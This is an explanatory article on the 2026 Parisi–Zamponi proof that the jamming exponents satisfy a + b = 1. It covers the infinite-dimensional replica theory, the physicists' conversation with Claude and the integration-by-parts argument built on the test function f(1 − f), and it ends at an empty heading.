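# How Claude supplied the key idea in the 2026 Parisi–Zamponi jamming proof

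## The relation a + b = 1 and why it had no proof

Jamming is the transition at which a disordered collection of particles, such as grains in a silo, becomes rigid. Its critical exponents are numbers that describe how steeply certain quantities vanish or grow without limit near the transition. In 2014 five theorists published an exact theory of jamming for spheres in infinitely many dimensions. Two of its exponents, a and b, added up to 1 to every digit they could compute, but they could not show why. *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* (Parisi and Zamponi, 2026) gives a proof that the pair found in conversation with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Giorgio Parisi, who received half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on disordered systems, and Francesco Zamponi were both among the five theorists.

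### Spheres in a box

In Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, Zamponi describes jamming using a box of tennis balls floating in zero gravity without friction. When there are only a few balls, they fly about like the molecules of a gas. Adding more balls or inflating them leaves each one less room, until at some density its neighbours hold it in place. Slow compression can produce a crystal, like oranges stacked at a market, while fast compression leaves the balls jammed in a disordered but rigid arrangement. As the balls run out of room, they collide more and more often, and the pressure p grows until it becomes infinite at the jamming point.

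A jammed packing is isostatic, meaning it has just enough contacts to be rigid. In d dimensions each sphere can move in d independent directions, so n spheres need about nd contacts to block every motion. Two spheres share each contact, so each sphere has 2d contacts on average, or six in three dimensions. Breaking one contact gives the packing exactly one way to move.

Near this point three measurable quantities follow power laws. The density of pairs of spheres separated by a small gap h grows as h^(−α) as h goes to zero. Among spheres that touch, the proportion pressing on each other with a weak force F falls off as F^θ as F goes to zero. As the system approaches jamming, the mean square displacement Δ of a sphere rattling in its cage shrinks with pressure p as p^(−κ). In the infinite-dimensional theory α is 0.41269, θ is 0.42311 and κ is 1.41574.

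For comparison, Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues (2016) point out in their review, *Glass and Jamming Transitions*, that κ is 2 in a crystal and 1 in an ordinary glass, and that one would not expect power laws for small gaps or weak forces in either.

### Infinite dimension and the hierarchy of basins

Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues presented the 2014 theory in *Exact theory of dense amorphous hard spheres in high dimension III* (2013), which a journal published the following year. Theorists usually start from a case they can solve, such as a dilute gas or a perfect crystal, and add corrections. A dense disordered packing is close to neither, so this theory starts from infinite dimension instead.

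The problem becomes solvable in infinite dimension. The standard expansion for a fluid, the virial series, has one term for pairs of particles, one for triplets, and so on. In high dimension, two neighbours of the same sphere are almost never neighbours of each other, so the higher terms drop out. Only the first two remain, according to *Fractal free energy landscapes in structural glasses* (2014), a shorter account of the same theory. The problem of many interacting spheres then reduces to that of a single effective variable. Crystals are no obstacle either, because they form very slowly as the dimension rises.

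The theory rests on full replica symmetry breaking, or fullRSB, a scheme that Parisi devised around 1980 for spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions. The scheme takes several copies of the same glass, called replicas, and compares how far apart their configurations are. In an ordinary glass, all the copies move within one basin of configurations and every pair is equally far apart. The copies are therefore interchangeable, which is the symmetry in the name. When the glass is compressed further, it reaches the Gardner transition, where the basin divides into smaller basins, which divide again, and so on. The distance between two configurations then depends on how many levels of basin they share. "Full" means that this hierarchy has infinitely many levels, with no gap between one level and the next.

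The theory always places jamming inside this phase. This affects the exponents, because any version with a finite number of levels gives κ = 1 and a force distribution that stays finite at zero force. The non-trivial power laws appear only with the full hierarchy.

### Where a, b and c come from

A number y labels the levels of the hierarchy, starting at 1 for the widest basins and increasing towards the narrowest. Its maximum is proportional to the pressure, which becomes infinite at jamming, so there y has no upper limit. The basin sizes shrink as y^(−κ). A related function of y, which determines the basin sizes, falls as y^(−c), where c = κ − 1 is the first of the three exponents.

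The other two describe a distribution, P(y, h), which gives the weight at level y of each value of a variable h. Positive h corresponds to pairs of spheres with a gap between them, and negative h, near jamming, to pairs in contact, with −h proportional to the force. For large y the distribution has a tall peak at negative h, whose height grows as y^c, and it stays finite at positive h. Between them lies a narrow matching region around h = 0, where the distribution has the form

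P(y, h) = y^a p₁(t), with t proportional to h y^b.

So a sets the height of the distribution in this region and b sets how fast the region narrows. The function p₁ gives the shape.

The region must join smoothly to the regions on either side, which connects a, b and c to measurable quantities. On the right, p₁ must fall as t^(−α), so the distribution there is y^(a − bα) h^(−α), which can stay finite for large y only if α = a/b. On the left, p₁ must grow as |t|^θ, and the powers of y match those of the neighbouring peak only if a + bθ = c + cθ, which gives θ = (c − a)/(b − c).

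One relation among the three exponents was easy to prove. The distribution diffuses and drifts from one level to the next. Substituting the form above into its equation produces a diffusion term proportional to y^(2b − c − 2) and drift terms proportional to y^(−1). If the powers differ, one process dominates the other and no sensible equation for p₁ remains. The powers are equal when b = (1 + c)/2. Charbonneau and colleagues proved the relation this way in the 2014 theory, which left a and c to be determined.

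### The equations for J and p₁

Two functions of t carry the rest of the problem. The first, J(t), belongs to the free energy. Hard spheres cannot overlap, and this prohibition enters the theory as a function with a kink in its slope at h = 0: a parabola for negative h and zero for positive h. J is the correction that smooths it. Writing H(−t) for the step function that equals 1 for negative t and 0 for positive t, the equation is

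(c/2) J″ = [−b + c H(−t)] t J′ + J − H(−t) + (c²/4)(J′)²,

and J must go to 1 on the far left and to 0 on the far right. The second derivative on the left side is a diffusion term. J itself and the term −b t J′ arise from the change of scale between one level and the next, while the two terms with H(−t) represent the repulsion between spheres and act on the left half only. The last term contains the square of J′, which makes the equation nonlinear. The theorists solved it numerically.

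The second equation is for p₁:

(c/2) p₁″ = [a − c H(−t)] p₁ + [b − c H(−t)] t p₁′ − (c²/2)(p₁′J′ + p₁J″).

Its structure is similar, with a diffusion term on the left side. The terms with a and b again come from the change of scale, and those with H(−t) describe a drift due to the repulsion. The final bracket is the derivative of the product p₁J′ and describes a second drift, along the slope of J. This equation is linear, so any multiple of a solution is also a solution. The physical solution must be positive because p₁ comes from a probability.

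A third function combines the step with J:

f(t) = H(−t) + (c/2) J″(t).

Up to sign, f is the curvature of the smoothed free energy. Without smoothing, f would be just the step. The second derivative of J has a jump at t = 0 that cancels the step's jump, so f goes continuously from 1 on the far left to 0 on the far right. The 2014 paper uses this combination inside longer formulas without naming it. Parisi and Zamponi named it because their proof depends on it.

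### How a and c get their values

Once c is fixed, b equals (1 + c)/2 and the equation for J can be solved. The behaviour of p₁ at its two ends then determines a.

Far to the right, J no longer matters, and the equation has two kinds of solution: the power law t^(−a/b) that the matching requires, and one that explodes roughly as exp(bt²/c). On the far left, too, one kind of solution follows a power law and the other explodes. A second-order linear equation has two free constants, but one of them only sets the overall size of p₁, which leaves a single constant to adjust to avoid both explosions. This works only for special values of a, and the requirement that p₁ be positive picks out the right one. In practice, one solves the equation numerically and finds a by bisection.

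This determines a as a function of c. Charbonneau and colleagues first tried a toy model with J set to zero, in which c = 0.4 gives a = 0.29110 and c = 0.5 gives a = 0.38923. They remarked that even the toy model's condition on a is too complicated to yield a simple ratio of polynomials in c. Restoring J lowers a slightly.

Now for c, which follows from stability. The fullRSB solution is a stationary point of an entropy that depends on the distances between replicas, and one can ask what happens if these distances change a little. The answer lies in the eigenvalues of a matrix. One of them, the replicon, is exactly zero throughout the fullRSB phase, so the solution sits at the very edge of instability. This is phase-space marginal stability. As a formula it states that a certain integral over the distribution P equals 1 at every level y. (The same formula, taken at large y, gives the 2d contacts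 per sphere of an isostatic packing.)

An integral that equals 1 at every level has zero derivative with respect to y. Working out that derivative for large y, the theorists found that only the matching region contributes, and the result is a condition on p₁ and f:

∫ p₁ (f′)² dt = 2 ∫ p₁ f²(1 − f) dt.

If D is the integral on the left and N is the one on the right, the equation is D = 2N. To calculate the exponents, one chooses c, solves for J, finds a and p₁, computes D and N, and repeats with an adjusted c until D = 2N.

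| Exponent | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.29213 | height of the distribution in the matching region, y^a |
| b = (1 + c)/2 | 0.70787 | width of the matching region, y^(−b) |
| c | 0.41574 | height of the peak at negative h, y^c |
| α = a/b | 0.41269 | small gaps, h^(−α) |
| θ = (c − a)/(b − c) | 0.42311 | weak forces, F^θ |
| κ = 1 + c | 1.41574 | displacement under pressure, p^(−κ) |

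The first two values add up to 1.00000. Charbonneau and colleagues put the error in each at less than one unit in the last digit, and wrote that the relation holds to arbitrary numerical precision.

The relation a + b = 1 can hold at only one value of c, because a and b both grow with c. In the toy model, their sum is 0.991 at c = 0.4 and 1.139 at c = 0.5. The full calculation shows that the sum equals 1 at the value of c that stability selects, but nothing in the search above gives a reason to expect this.

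### The same exponents from mechanics

A second line of work also led to this relation, which made the numerical agreement more than a curiosity. In *Stability at Random Close Packing*, Wyart (2012) examined what happens when one contact opens in an ordinary packing of n hard spheres under pressure, without using replicas or infinite dimension.

Because the packing is isostatic, opening a contact by a distance s produces a single collective motion in which all the other contacts stay closed. Wyart calculated the resulting change in volume, which has a positive term proportional to sF, where F is the force that the contact carried, and a negative term proportional to n s². For small s, the packing expands and the pressure pushes it back. Once s exceeds a distance of order F/n, the packing is denser than it was originally, and the pressure pushes it towards a new arrangement. The original packing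 survives only if two other spheres touch before s reaches that distance and block the motion.

The weakest contact is the most dangerous. If forces follow F^θ, the weakest of roughly n forces is of order n^(−1/(1 + θ)), and the critical distance is smaller by a further factor of n, which makes it n^(−(2 + θ)/(1 + θ)). If gaps follow h^(−α), the smallest gap is of order n^(−1/(1 − α)). Stability in a large packing requires the gap to close before the critical distance, and comparing the two powers gives

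α ≥ 1/(2 + θ).

A packing that violated this bound would rearrange in a large avalanche of opening and closing contacts. Wyart argued that such avalanches continue as a packing forms and stop as soon as the bound holds, which leaves the packing at the limit, with α = 1/(2 + θ). This assumption is called mechanical marginal stability. He acknowledged that he had only rough measurements to support it at the time.

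A relation for κ followed. Earlier work had treated all contacts as equally stiff and arrived at κ = 3/2. DeGiuli, Lerner and colleagues (2014), in *The force distribution affects vibrational properties in hard sphere glasses*, took into account that a contact under a weak force acts as a very soft spring, with a stiffness that goes as the square of the force. The many weak contacts soften the whole network. Assuming again that the packing is at the edge of instability, they obtained

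κ = 2 − 2/(3 + θ).

With θ = 0.42311 from the 2014 theory, the two relations give α = 0.41269 and κ = 1.41574, which match the theory's values in every digit.

This agreement is the relation a + b = 1 in another form. If a + b = 1, then b = (1 + c)/2 implies c = b − a and b − c = a. The force exponent becomes θ = (b − 2a)/a, so 2 + θ = b/a = 1/α, which is Wyart's relation. Adding 1 gives 3 + θ = (a + b)/a = 1/a, and since κ = 1 + c = 2 − 2a, the relation for κ follows. If a + b were not 1, the two theories would disagree.

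The two lines were entirely independent for α, because Wyart's bound came before the 2014 theory had produced any numbers. DeGiuli and colleagues used nothing from replica theory in their derivation, but they already knew the value 1.41574 when they corrected the earlier 3/2, and they thanked the other group for sharing its preprint.

### Do real packings have these exponents?

For a while, the force exponent θ was the unsettled part of the comparison. Earlier measurements ranged from 0.2 to 0.45, as Charbonneau and colleagues noted in the 2014 paper, so some were close to the predicted 0.42 and others were far below it. Lerner, Düring and Wyart (2013) found the cause in *Low-energy non-linear excitations in sphere packings*. Opening a weak contact often moves the whole packing, as Wyart had supposed, but sometimes it only buckles a few particles and barely moves the rest. The two kinds of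 contact have different exponents, about 0.44 for those that produce extended motions and 0.17 for those that produce buckling.

Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues (2014), in *Jamming Criticality Revealed by Removing Localized Buckling Excitations*, then separated the two by counting each particle's contacts. A particle that can buckle nearly always has d + 1 contacts, the minimum that can hold it in place. They simulated packings of up to 16,384 particles in two, three and four dimensions and set aside the forces on all such particles. The remaining forces followed a power law with an exponent consistent with 0.42311. The forces set aside had an exponent consistent with 0.17462, the value of 1 − 2α that mechanical stability requires for buckling. Particles that can buckle become exponentially rare as the dimension rises, which explains why they don't appear in the infinite-dimensional theory.

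In *Experimental observations of marginal criticality in granular materials*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2022) measured forces and gaps in a layer of jammed photoelastic disks, whose optical properties reveal the stress inside them. They found 0.44 ± 0.02 for θ and 0.43 ± 0.03 for α. This is good evidence that the theory describes real matter, but the error bars are too large to show whether a + b is exactly 1 or a few per cent away.

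### What a proof had to do

Phase-space marginal stability is a property of a stationary point in a replica calculation, whereas mechanical marginal stability is a property of a network of forces between spheres and rests on physical assumptions about how such networks move. A proof of a + b = 1 derives the mechanical relations from the replica theory, and so shows that in infinite dimension phase-space marginal stability implies the exponents of mechanical marginal stability.

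Parisi and Zamponi write in their discussion that the two notions coincide "at the level of critical exponents", and that whether one can derive the fullRSB structure from mechanical stability remains an open problem. In their introduction they describe the result as proving the two notions equivalent, which is a bit strong.

The 2014 paper listed the connection first among things to explore, and described a + b = 1 as "a relation that we were not able to prove". The difficulty comes from how the exponents arise. The value of a depends on how p₁ behaves at both ends of an infinite line, and p₁ depends in turn on J, which solves a nonlinear equation. The value of c depends on integrals of p₁ and J. The equation for p₁ allows a whole curve of pairs (a, c), and the condition D = 2N picks one point on that curve without any visible reference to a + b. Neither condition gives the relation by itself,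 so a proof had to combine them without an explicit formula for p₁ or J.

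## The conversation, from numerical code to a request for a proof

Asking an AI model was Parisi's idea, according to Physics World. Nobody had made progress on a + b = 1 for a decade, and Live Science's *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math* reports that Parisi thought generative AI might offer a fresh perspective. He and Zamponi were also curious about the models themselves. Avico (2026) writes in *Due fisici e un'intelligenza artificiale hanno risolto un problema matematico decennale* that they took up the old problem as an ideal test for new AI. Lee (2026), in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*, quotes Zamponi as saying that they hoped to learn something new about the equations.

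### Why this problem, and why Claude

The problem suited a language model because it had a precise conjecture and a known numerical answer, and lacked only a proof. Language models can produce arguments that look right but are wrong, so it helps to have the numerical solution. Anyone who has it can calculate both sides of a proposed formula and check whether they agree before going through the derivation line by line.

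The problem was also self-contained. The replica calculation behind it is long, but near jamming it reduces to the equation for J, the equation for p₁ and the condition D = 2N. Parisi and Zamponi take all three as given in their proof. Claude could therefore treat the problem as a question about two differential equations on a line, without having to derive anything about spheres.

Bucci (2026), in *L'AI dimostra un teorema. Ma è il matematico a spiegare perché funziona*, offers a more general reason. A language model produces plausible continuations of a text, which in mathematics include changes of variable, candidate identities and intermediate lemmas. Some will be wrong, but mathematicians can test them increasingly strictly, up to a mechanical check of every line. Bucci adds that when a new problem resembles families of problems that mathematicians have already written about, a model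 can suggest a step that nobody has tried in that setting.

This is plausible for the jamming equations, but it is an explanation after the fact, and predicting which problems AI could help solve would not have been easy. Zamponi has since worked with AI on a different problem, in which spheres are placed at random and never moved. He told Live Science that AI greatly speeds up coding for that problem, but that he has had to supply the vast majority of the ideas himself.

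Physics World reports that the two physicists considered Claude better than its competitors at coding and mathematical reasoning, which explains why they used it. The article doesn't mention anyone trying another company's model on the same problem, and the physicists' preference is not evidence that another model would have failed.

### Numbers first

Parisi and Zamponi write that Claude first had to study the equations numerically and produce a C++ program that solves them. They first wanted to verify the conjecture to high precision, and they asked for an analytic proof "only at the end".

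Later accounts give the same order of events but a slightly different purpose. Zamponi told Physics World that they had Claude reproduce their group's old calculations and then took "the natural next step". In Lee's and Live Science's versions, the hope of solving the old puzzle comes first, and the numerical work seems more like preparation. In the preprint, the earliest of these accounts, the request for a proof reads almost like an afterthought. It is unclear whether the two physicists planned from the beginning to ask for one.

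The first prompt asked for C++ code that solves the equation for J by the shooting method. To solve a second-order equation step by step, a program needs the value and slope of the solution at one point, such as J(0) and J′(0). These are not known in advance, because the theory fixes J only at the two far ends. The shooting method starts with a guess for both, integrates outwards and corrects the guess based on where the solution ends up.

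One could compute J by fixing a trial value of J(0), choosing a slope and integrating to the right. If the slope is slightly off, J drifts up or down, roughly as t^1.4, instead of settling at 0. Given one slope that makes J drift up and another that makes it drift down, one can find the right slope by repeatedly halving the interval between them. The same search on the left, where J must settle at 1, will usually give a different slope. One then adjusts J(0) until the two slopes agree and the halves join into a single solution.

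Parisi and Zamponi note that the nonlinear equation has a series of solutions, and that in all but one of them the function f takes negative values somewhere. Only the solution in which f stays between 0 and 1 corresponds to the physical theory, so a program has to start its search close enough to that solution to avoid finding another.

Each round of the search for c begins by finding J, so an error in J carries over into a, and both errors carry over into c.

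The target accuracy was 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the 2014 values were given to five decimal places. The work later moved to quadruple precision, which stores about 34 significant digits of each number instead of the usual 16.

The equation for p₁ shows why the usual 16 digits can be too few. For the physical values of b and c, the exploding solution on the right grows roughly as exp(1.7t²). This factor is about 4.5 million at t = 3 and about 3 × 10¹⁸ at t = 5. A rounding error in the sixteenth digit at t = 0 can therefore become much larger than the true solution by t = 5. With 34 digits, the corresponding error at t = 5 is below 10⁻¹⁵. The true solution decays slowly, as t^(−0.41), so one has to follow it some distance to see whether it has the right form.

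The physicists hardly needed the extra digits to believe the conjecture. Besides obtaining the 2014 result, they had solved the problem numerically with a p₁ that crosses zero once, which Parisi and Zamponi mention for the first time in the preprint. Such a p₁ has no physical meaning, but it solves the same equation. It gives a different a for each c, so the condition D = 2N has to select a different c as well. They still found that a + b was 1. A second pair of values with the same sum makes coincidence less likely and suggests that the relation follows from the form of the equations and does not depend on p₁ being positive.

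The numerical phase was useful mainly as a test of Claude and of what Parisi had typed, because a program that reproduces the known exponents very probably contains the right equations.

### The mistyped equation

At one point it did not. Parisi had mistyped the equation, and Claude reported that the equation as it stood had no solution.

A single wrong sign can cause this. For example, suppose the term −H(−t) in the equation for J were +H(−t). Far to the left, where J should level off and its derivatives vanish, the equation would then reduce to J + 1 = 0. J could level off only at −1, so no choice of starting values would bring it to 1.

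A failed search alone would not have justified Claude's report, since a shooting program also fails when the initial guesses are poor or the code has a bug. An argument about the two ends, like the one above, does rule out a solution. The report was useful either way, because it led Parisi to recheck what he had typed. If Claude had quietly changed the boundary conditions to get a curve out of the program, the later request for a proof could have started from the wrong equation.

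Parisi and Zamponi's preprint leaves out details of the conversation such as the shooting method, the target accuracy, the change of precision and the typing error. Their published summary of the numerical phase is only a few sentences long.

### The request for a proof

Once Claude had reproduced the old results, the physicists asked it, "If a + b = 1, can you prove why?" Zamponi gave this wording in an interview with Physics World some months later, so it may be a paraphrase of the actual prompt.

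Claude had much more to work with than that one question, because a language model produces each answer from the text of the conversation up to that point. The numerical check requires both equations and the condition D = 2N, so the conversation must have contained all three in some form. It also contained the program and its results, which made it almost certain that the statement Claude had to prove was true.

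The condition D = 2N was probably the most helpful part of the context. Its two integrals contain (f′)² and f²(1 − f), and Claude then built its proof on the test function f(1 − f), which has the same ingredients. But the condition was already in the 2014 paper, and Parisi and Zamponi write that they had never tried this approach. The context stated the problem completely, but the authors had no method to add to it.

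Some Italian coverage puts more weight on human guidance. Zazoom's *Giorgio Parisi risolve un rompicapo fisico decennale con l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an item on a news aggregator, carries a headline in which Parisi says that the AI had the idea but he steered it. A headline beside it, from the newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano, states that Claude would never have succeeded without days of instruction and guidance. This seems to conflict with the preprint, where the authors write that Opus 4.7 derived the proof "with minimal supervision".

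Both descriptions can be right if most of the guidance went into the numerical phase. Bucci says the physicists guided the model through the numerical study and the C++ code, and the proof came afterwards. This guidance was a real contribution, since it gave the model correct equations and established that it could handle them, but it is different from suggesting how the proof should go. Headlines are weak evidence, though, and "days" may only loosely describe how long the conversation took.

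### Two models and 40 prompts

The physicists used two versions of Claude. Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's larger and more capable line of models, produced the proof and corrected the inconsistencies they pointed out in an early version. They used Sonnet 4.6, from the mid-sized line, to refine some minor steps. Parisi and Zamponi do not explicitly say which model wrote the C++ program, but it was most likely Opus, because they discuss the numerical phase directly after naming Opus 4.7 and refer there to "the model". In that case, the model that found the proof had the numerical work in its own context.

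They also write that "the conversation contains 40 prompts", but it is unclear whether this covers both models. The sentence ends the paragraph on Opus 4.7, before they describe what Sonnet did, and refers to one conversation, which suggests the count is for Opus alone. But they begin the same paragraph by crediting the proof to interaction with both models, and they deposited the text of "the conversations", in the plural. Live Science reports that it took 40 prompts to reach a publishable solution, which would include Sonnet's refinements, but doesn't break the number down.

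On either reading, 40 is a poor measure of how much help Claude needed with the proof. The count includes the numerical phase, and the request for a proof came only at the end, so Opus 4.7 must have received fewer than 40 prompts about the proof, perhaps far fewer. The count also doesn't show how much each prompt contained, since a prompt may be a full set of equations or a request to continue.

### The transcript as a source

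Parisi and Zamponi deposited the full text of the conversations in Zenodo, an open research data archive run by the physics laboratory CERN. Such a record of how a mathematical idea arose is unusual, because mathematicians normally reconstruct how they found a proof from memory, often years later and with the finished argument in mind. The prompts and answers appear in their original order, so a reader can check whether a hint came before the idea, what the first draft contained and who noticed which mistake.

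The press coverage can't replace it. Bucci relies on the preprint for the history of the proof, Lee quotes a press statement, and Physics World and Live Science quote Zamponi. The articles all place the numerical work before the proof, but they depend on the same two people, so their agreement adds little to what the authors had already written.

The transcript's completeness rests on the authors' word, and it would not show what they discussed with each other between prompts or whether they had made other attempts that they did not deposit. Zamponi told Physics World that when an AI sparks a new idea, its "thought processes" should be on the public record. The transcript preserves the text Claude wrote, but a model's written explanation need not match the computation that produced it. The transcript is therefore much stronger evidence about what the physicists gave Claude than about where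 Claude's idea came from.

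## The test function f(1 − f), the step Claude produced

Claude's proof finds the relation between the exponents without solving for p₁ or J. It multiplies the equation for p₁ by f(1 − f) and integrates over all t. Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving an equation that relates K, the integral of p₁f(1 − f), to D and N, the integrals in the stability condition D = 2N. Applying that condition reduces the equation to (1 − a − b)K = 0. A reader who knows the chain rule and integration by parts can check every step.

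### How a test function works

Integrating an equation over the whole line can fix an unknown number in it even when nobody has the solution. Take

p″ + t p′ + λp = 0,

where p is a positive function that dies away quickly at both ends and λ is an unknown number, like a in the equation for p₁. One could find λ numerically, by trying values until p behaves properly at both ends. Integrating is quicker. The integral of p″ is the total change in p′, which is zero because p is flat at both ends. Integration by parts turns the integral of t p′ into minus the integral of p. This leaves

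(λ − 1) ∫ p dt = 0.

A positive function cannot have a zero integral, so λ = 1. The solution is the bell curve exp(−t²/2), but the argument does not depend on this.

One can get more out of the equation by multiplying it by some function ξ(t) before integrating. Integration by parts then moves all the derivatives from p to ξ:

∫ p [ξ″ − tξ′ + (λ − 1)ξ] dt = 0.

This holds for every smooth function ξ, called a test function, that does not grow too fast. Choosing ξ = 1 gives the previous result. With λ = 1, choosing ξ = t² shows that p and t²p have the same integral, so the bell curve has variance 1. Choosing ξ = t gives (λ − 2) ∫ t p dt = 0, which does not determine λ because the integral is zero for a symmetric curve.

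The same equation has a solution that changes sign, t exp(−t²/2), with λ = 2. Its integral is zero, so choosing ξ = 1 does not determine λ in that case. The method therefore requires finding a test function that isolates the unknown number and showing that the integral multiplying that number is not zero. In the jamming proof, that integral is K.

### The relation for p₁

The equation for p₁ has more terms, but the procedure is the same. With H short for the step function H(−t), it reads

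(c/2) p₁″ = (a − cH) p₁ + (b − cH) t p₁′ − (c²/2)(p₁′J′ + p₁J″).

Now multiply by ξ and integrate each term:

- The diffusion term needs two integrations by parts, which turn p₁″ξ into p₁ξ″.
- The term with t p₁′ needs one, which turns (b − cH) t p₁′ξ into −p₁(b − cH)(ξ + tξ′). The step H changes only at t = 0, where the factor t is zero, so its jump adds nothing.
- The last bracket is the derivative of p₁J′, so one integration by parts turns it into −p₁J′ξ′.

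Collecting everything on one side gives

∫ p₁ [(c/2)ξ″ − (a − cH)ξ + (b − cH)(ξ + tξ′) − (c²/2)J′ξ′] dt = 0.

Parisi and Zamponi state this as Lemma 8. It becomes simpler when one multiplies out the brackets, because the two terms cHξ have opposite signs:

∫ p₁ [(c/2)ξ″ + (b − a)ξ + (b − cH) tξ′ − (c²/2)J′ξ′] dt = 0.

The exponent a now appears only once, in the factor b − a.

Lemma 8 requires the test function ξ and its derivative ξ′ to vanish faster than any exponential at both ends, to make up for the behavior of p₁. On the far left p₁ grows as |t|^0.42, and on the far right it falls only as t^(−0.41), too slowly for its integral to be finite. In the bell-curve example p vanished quickly at both ends, so even ξ = 1 was allowed.

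Parisi and Zamponi say the crucial idea was choosing a ξ that makes the relation useful. The integration by parts was not new, and they call it trivial.

### An equation for f

The test function in the proof is built from f = H + (c/2)J″, so the next step is to find out what equation f obeys. The equation for J is

(c/2) J″ = (−b + cH) t J′ + J − H + (c²/4)(J′)².

Moving H to the left side turns that side into f:

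f = (−b + cH) t J′ + J + (c²/4)(J′)².

On either side of t = 0 the step is constant, so one can differentiate twice without differentiating H:

f″ = (−b + cH)(2J″ + tJ‴) + J″ + (c²/2)[(J″)² + J′J‴].

By the definition of f, (c/2)J″ is f − H and (c/2)J‴ is f′. Multiplying the last equation by c/2 and replacing J″ and J‴ wherever possible gives

(c/2) f″ = (1 − 2b + 2cH)(f − H) + c(f − H)² + (c²/2)J′f′ − (b − cH) t f′.

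The first two terms look as if they depend on the side. They don't, and this is where the proof uses the relation b = (1 + c)/2 from the 2014 theory, which makes 1 − 2b equal to −c. On the right, H is 0 and the two terms add up to −cf + cf². On the left, H is 1 and they add up to c(f − 1) + c(f − 1)², which is c(f − 1)f. Both expressions equal −cf(1 − f). The equation for f is therefore

(c/2) f″ = −c f(1 − f) + (c²/2)J′f′ − (b − cH) t f′.

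This is Lemma 5 in the preprint. Any other value of b would have left an extra term containing f − H.

The function f must be smooth enough at t = 0 to be used in a test function, because a jump in f or f′ would produce extra terms in the integration by parts. There is no jump in f itself. In f′, the change in the step contributes −cJ′(0) and the jump in J″ contributes +cJ′(0), so the two cancel. In f″, the only remaining step multiplies t, which is zero there. Parisi and Zamponi conclude that f has two continuous derivatives everywhere.

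K, N and D are all finite because f(1 − f) decays at both ends, too fast for the slow growth of p₁ to offset. On the right, f approaches 0 roughly as exp(−bt²/c), and on the left it approaches 1 with an error of roughly exp(−(b − c)t²/c). With the known exponents, the coefficients of t² are about 1.70 and 0.70. At t = −5, the error is already down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, while |t|^0.42 is only about 2.

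### Inserting f(1 − f)

The function f(1 − f) is a single bump in the physical solution. It reaches its maximum of 1/4 where f is 1/2, and it vanishes quickly on the far left, where f is 1, and on the far right, where f is 0, as Lemma 8 requires.

With ξ = f(1 − f), the derivatives are

ξ′ = (1 − 2f) f′ and ξ″ = (1 − 2f) f″ − 2(f′)².

The equation for f supplies f″, so the diffusion term of the relation becomes

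(c/2)ξ″ = −c(1 − 2f) f(1 − f) + (c²/2)(1 − 2f) J′f′ − (b − cH)(1 − 2f) t f′ − c(f′)².

The relation for p₁ contains two more terms with ξ′. One of them, −(c²/2)J′ξ′, equals −(c²/2)(1 − 2f)J′f′ and cancels the term with J′f′. The other, (b − cH) tξ′, equals (b − cH)(1 − 2f) t f′ and cancels the term with t f′. Both cancellations hold at every t, without integration.

With them go the step function, the explicit factor t and every appearance of J outside f. The relation is now

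∫ p₁ [(b − a) f(1 − f) − c(1 − 2f) f(1 − f) − c(f′)²] dt = 0.

Multiplying out the middle term gives −cf(1 − f) + 2cf²(1 − f). The integral of p₁f²(1 − f) is N and the integral of p₁(f′)² is D, so

c(D − 2N) = (b − a − c)K.

Since b = (1 + c)/2, c is 2b − 1, and b − a − c is the same as 1 − a − b. This gives the integral identity, Theorem 9 in the preprint:

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K.

The stability condition D = 2N makes the left side zero, so a + b = 1 if K is not zero. In the numerical solution, f lies between 0 and 1 and p₁ is positive, so K is positive. Proving this without numerics takes a separate argument.

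The published exponents agree with the result, since b − a − c = 0.70787 − 0.29213 − 0.41574 = 0.00000. This only tests the conclusion, which everyone already believed. To test the identity itself, one can compare both sides at a value of c for which D ≠ 2N. A sign error in the derivation would show up there, whereas many wrong identities would pass at the physical point because both sides are zero.

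### What the identity explains

The identity explains why the numerical search for c ended where a + b is 1. It holds for every pair (a, c) that the equation for p₁ allows. Dividing it by c gives

D − 2N = (1 − a − b)K/c.

So, as long as K is positive, D − 2N and 1 − a − b have the same sign and reach zero together. Both are positive when the trial value of c is too small and negative when it is too large.

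The identity does not give the value of c. With b = (1 + c)/2 and a + b = 1, any one exponent determines the other two, but finding that exponent still requires solving the condition D = 2N numerically. Parisi and Zamponi note this in a remark.

It also accounts for their unpublished observation that a + b = 1 holds for a p₁ that crosses zero once. Theorem 9 requires p₁ to follow the right power laws at both ends, but its derivation doesn't require p₁ to be positive. The last step does change, since K could in principle vanish when p₁ has both signs, as the integral did for t exp(−t²/2). Parisi and Zamponi think it likely that K is generally nonzero for these other solutions, but prove it only for the positive one.

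### Why f(1 − f) and not another function

The test function f(1 − f) appears in the preprint without any explanation of how one might arrive at it. A short calculation, not included there, shows that there were few alternatives.

Suppose that ξ is any smooth function of f, written φ(f), with φ′ and φ″ for its derivatives with respect to f. The chain rule gives

ξ′ = φ′f′ and ξ″ = φ′f″ + φ″(f′)².

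When one replaces f″ using the equation for f, the terms with J′f′ and t f′ appear multiplied by φ′. The terms with ξ′ in the relation for p₁ contain the same factor, with the opposite sign. Both cancellations therefore happen for every φ, leaving

0 = ∫ p₁ [(b − a)φ − cφ′f(1 − f) + (c/2)φ″(f′)²] dt.

The stability condition can be used only if this relation contains D, the integral of p₁(f′)². The last term gives a multiple of D if φ″ is constant, which means that φ is quadratic in f. The integrals must also converge, which requires φ to be zero at f = 0 and f = 1. So φ is a multiple of f(1 − f), and the constant factor divides out.

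Other choices fail in instructive ways. The simplest one, ξ = f, tends to 1 on the left, where p₁ grows, so its integral is infinite. The choice ξ = f²(1 − f) does converge, and gives

(b − a − 2c)N + cD + 3c ∫ p₁ [f³(1 − f) − f(f′)²] dt = 0.

This relation is correct, but it contains an integral that the stability condition gives no information about. One could derive any number of such relations without getting closer to a + b = 1.

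The calculation covers only functions of f. A test function could also depend on t, J or J′, and nothing here rules out a different proof that uses one of those. But J itself is a worse starting point. If we put ξ = J into the relation for p₁, the terms with t J′ cancel as before, but half of the relation's (J′)² term remains, because the relation contains −(c²/2)(J′)² and the equation for J supplies only +(c²/4)(J′)². The cancellation is complete for f because f is made from a derivative of J, and differentiating the square produces a factor of 2.

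### Where the factor 2 comes from

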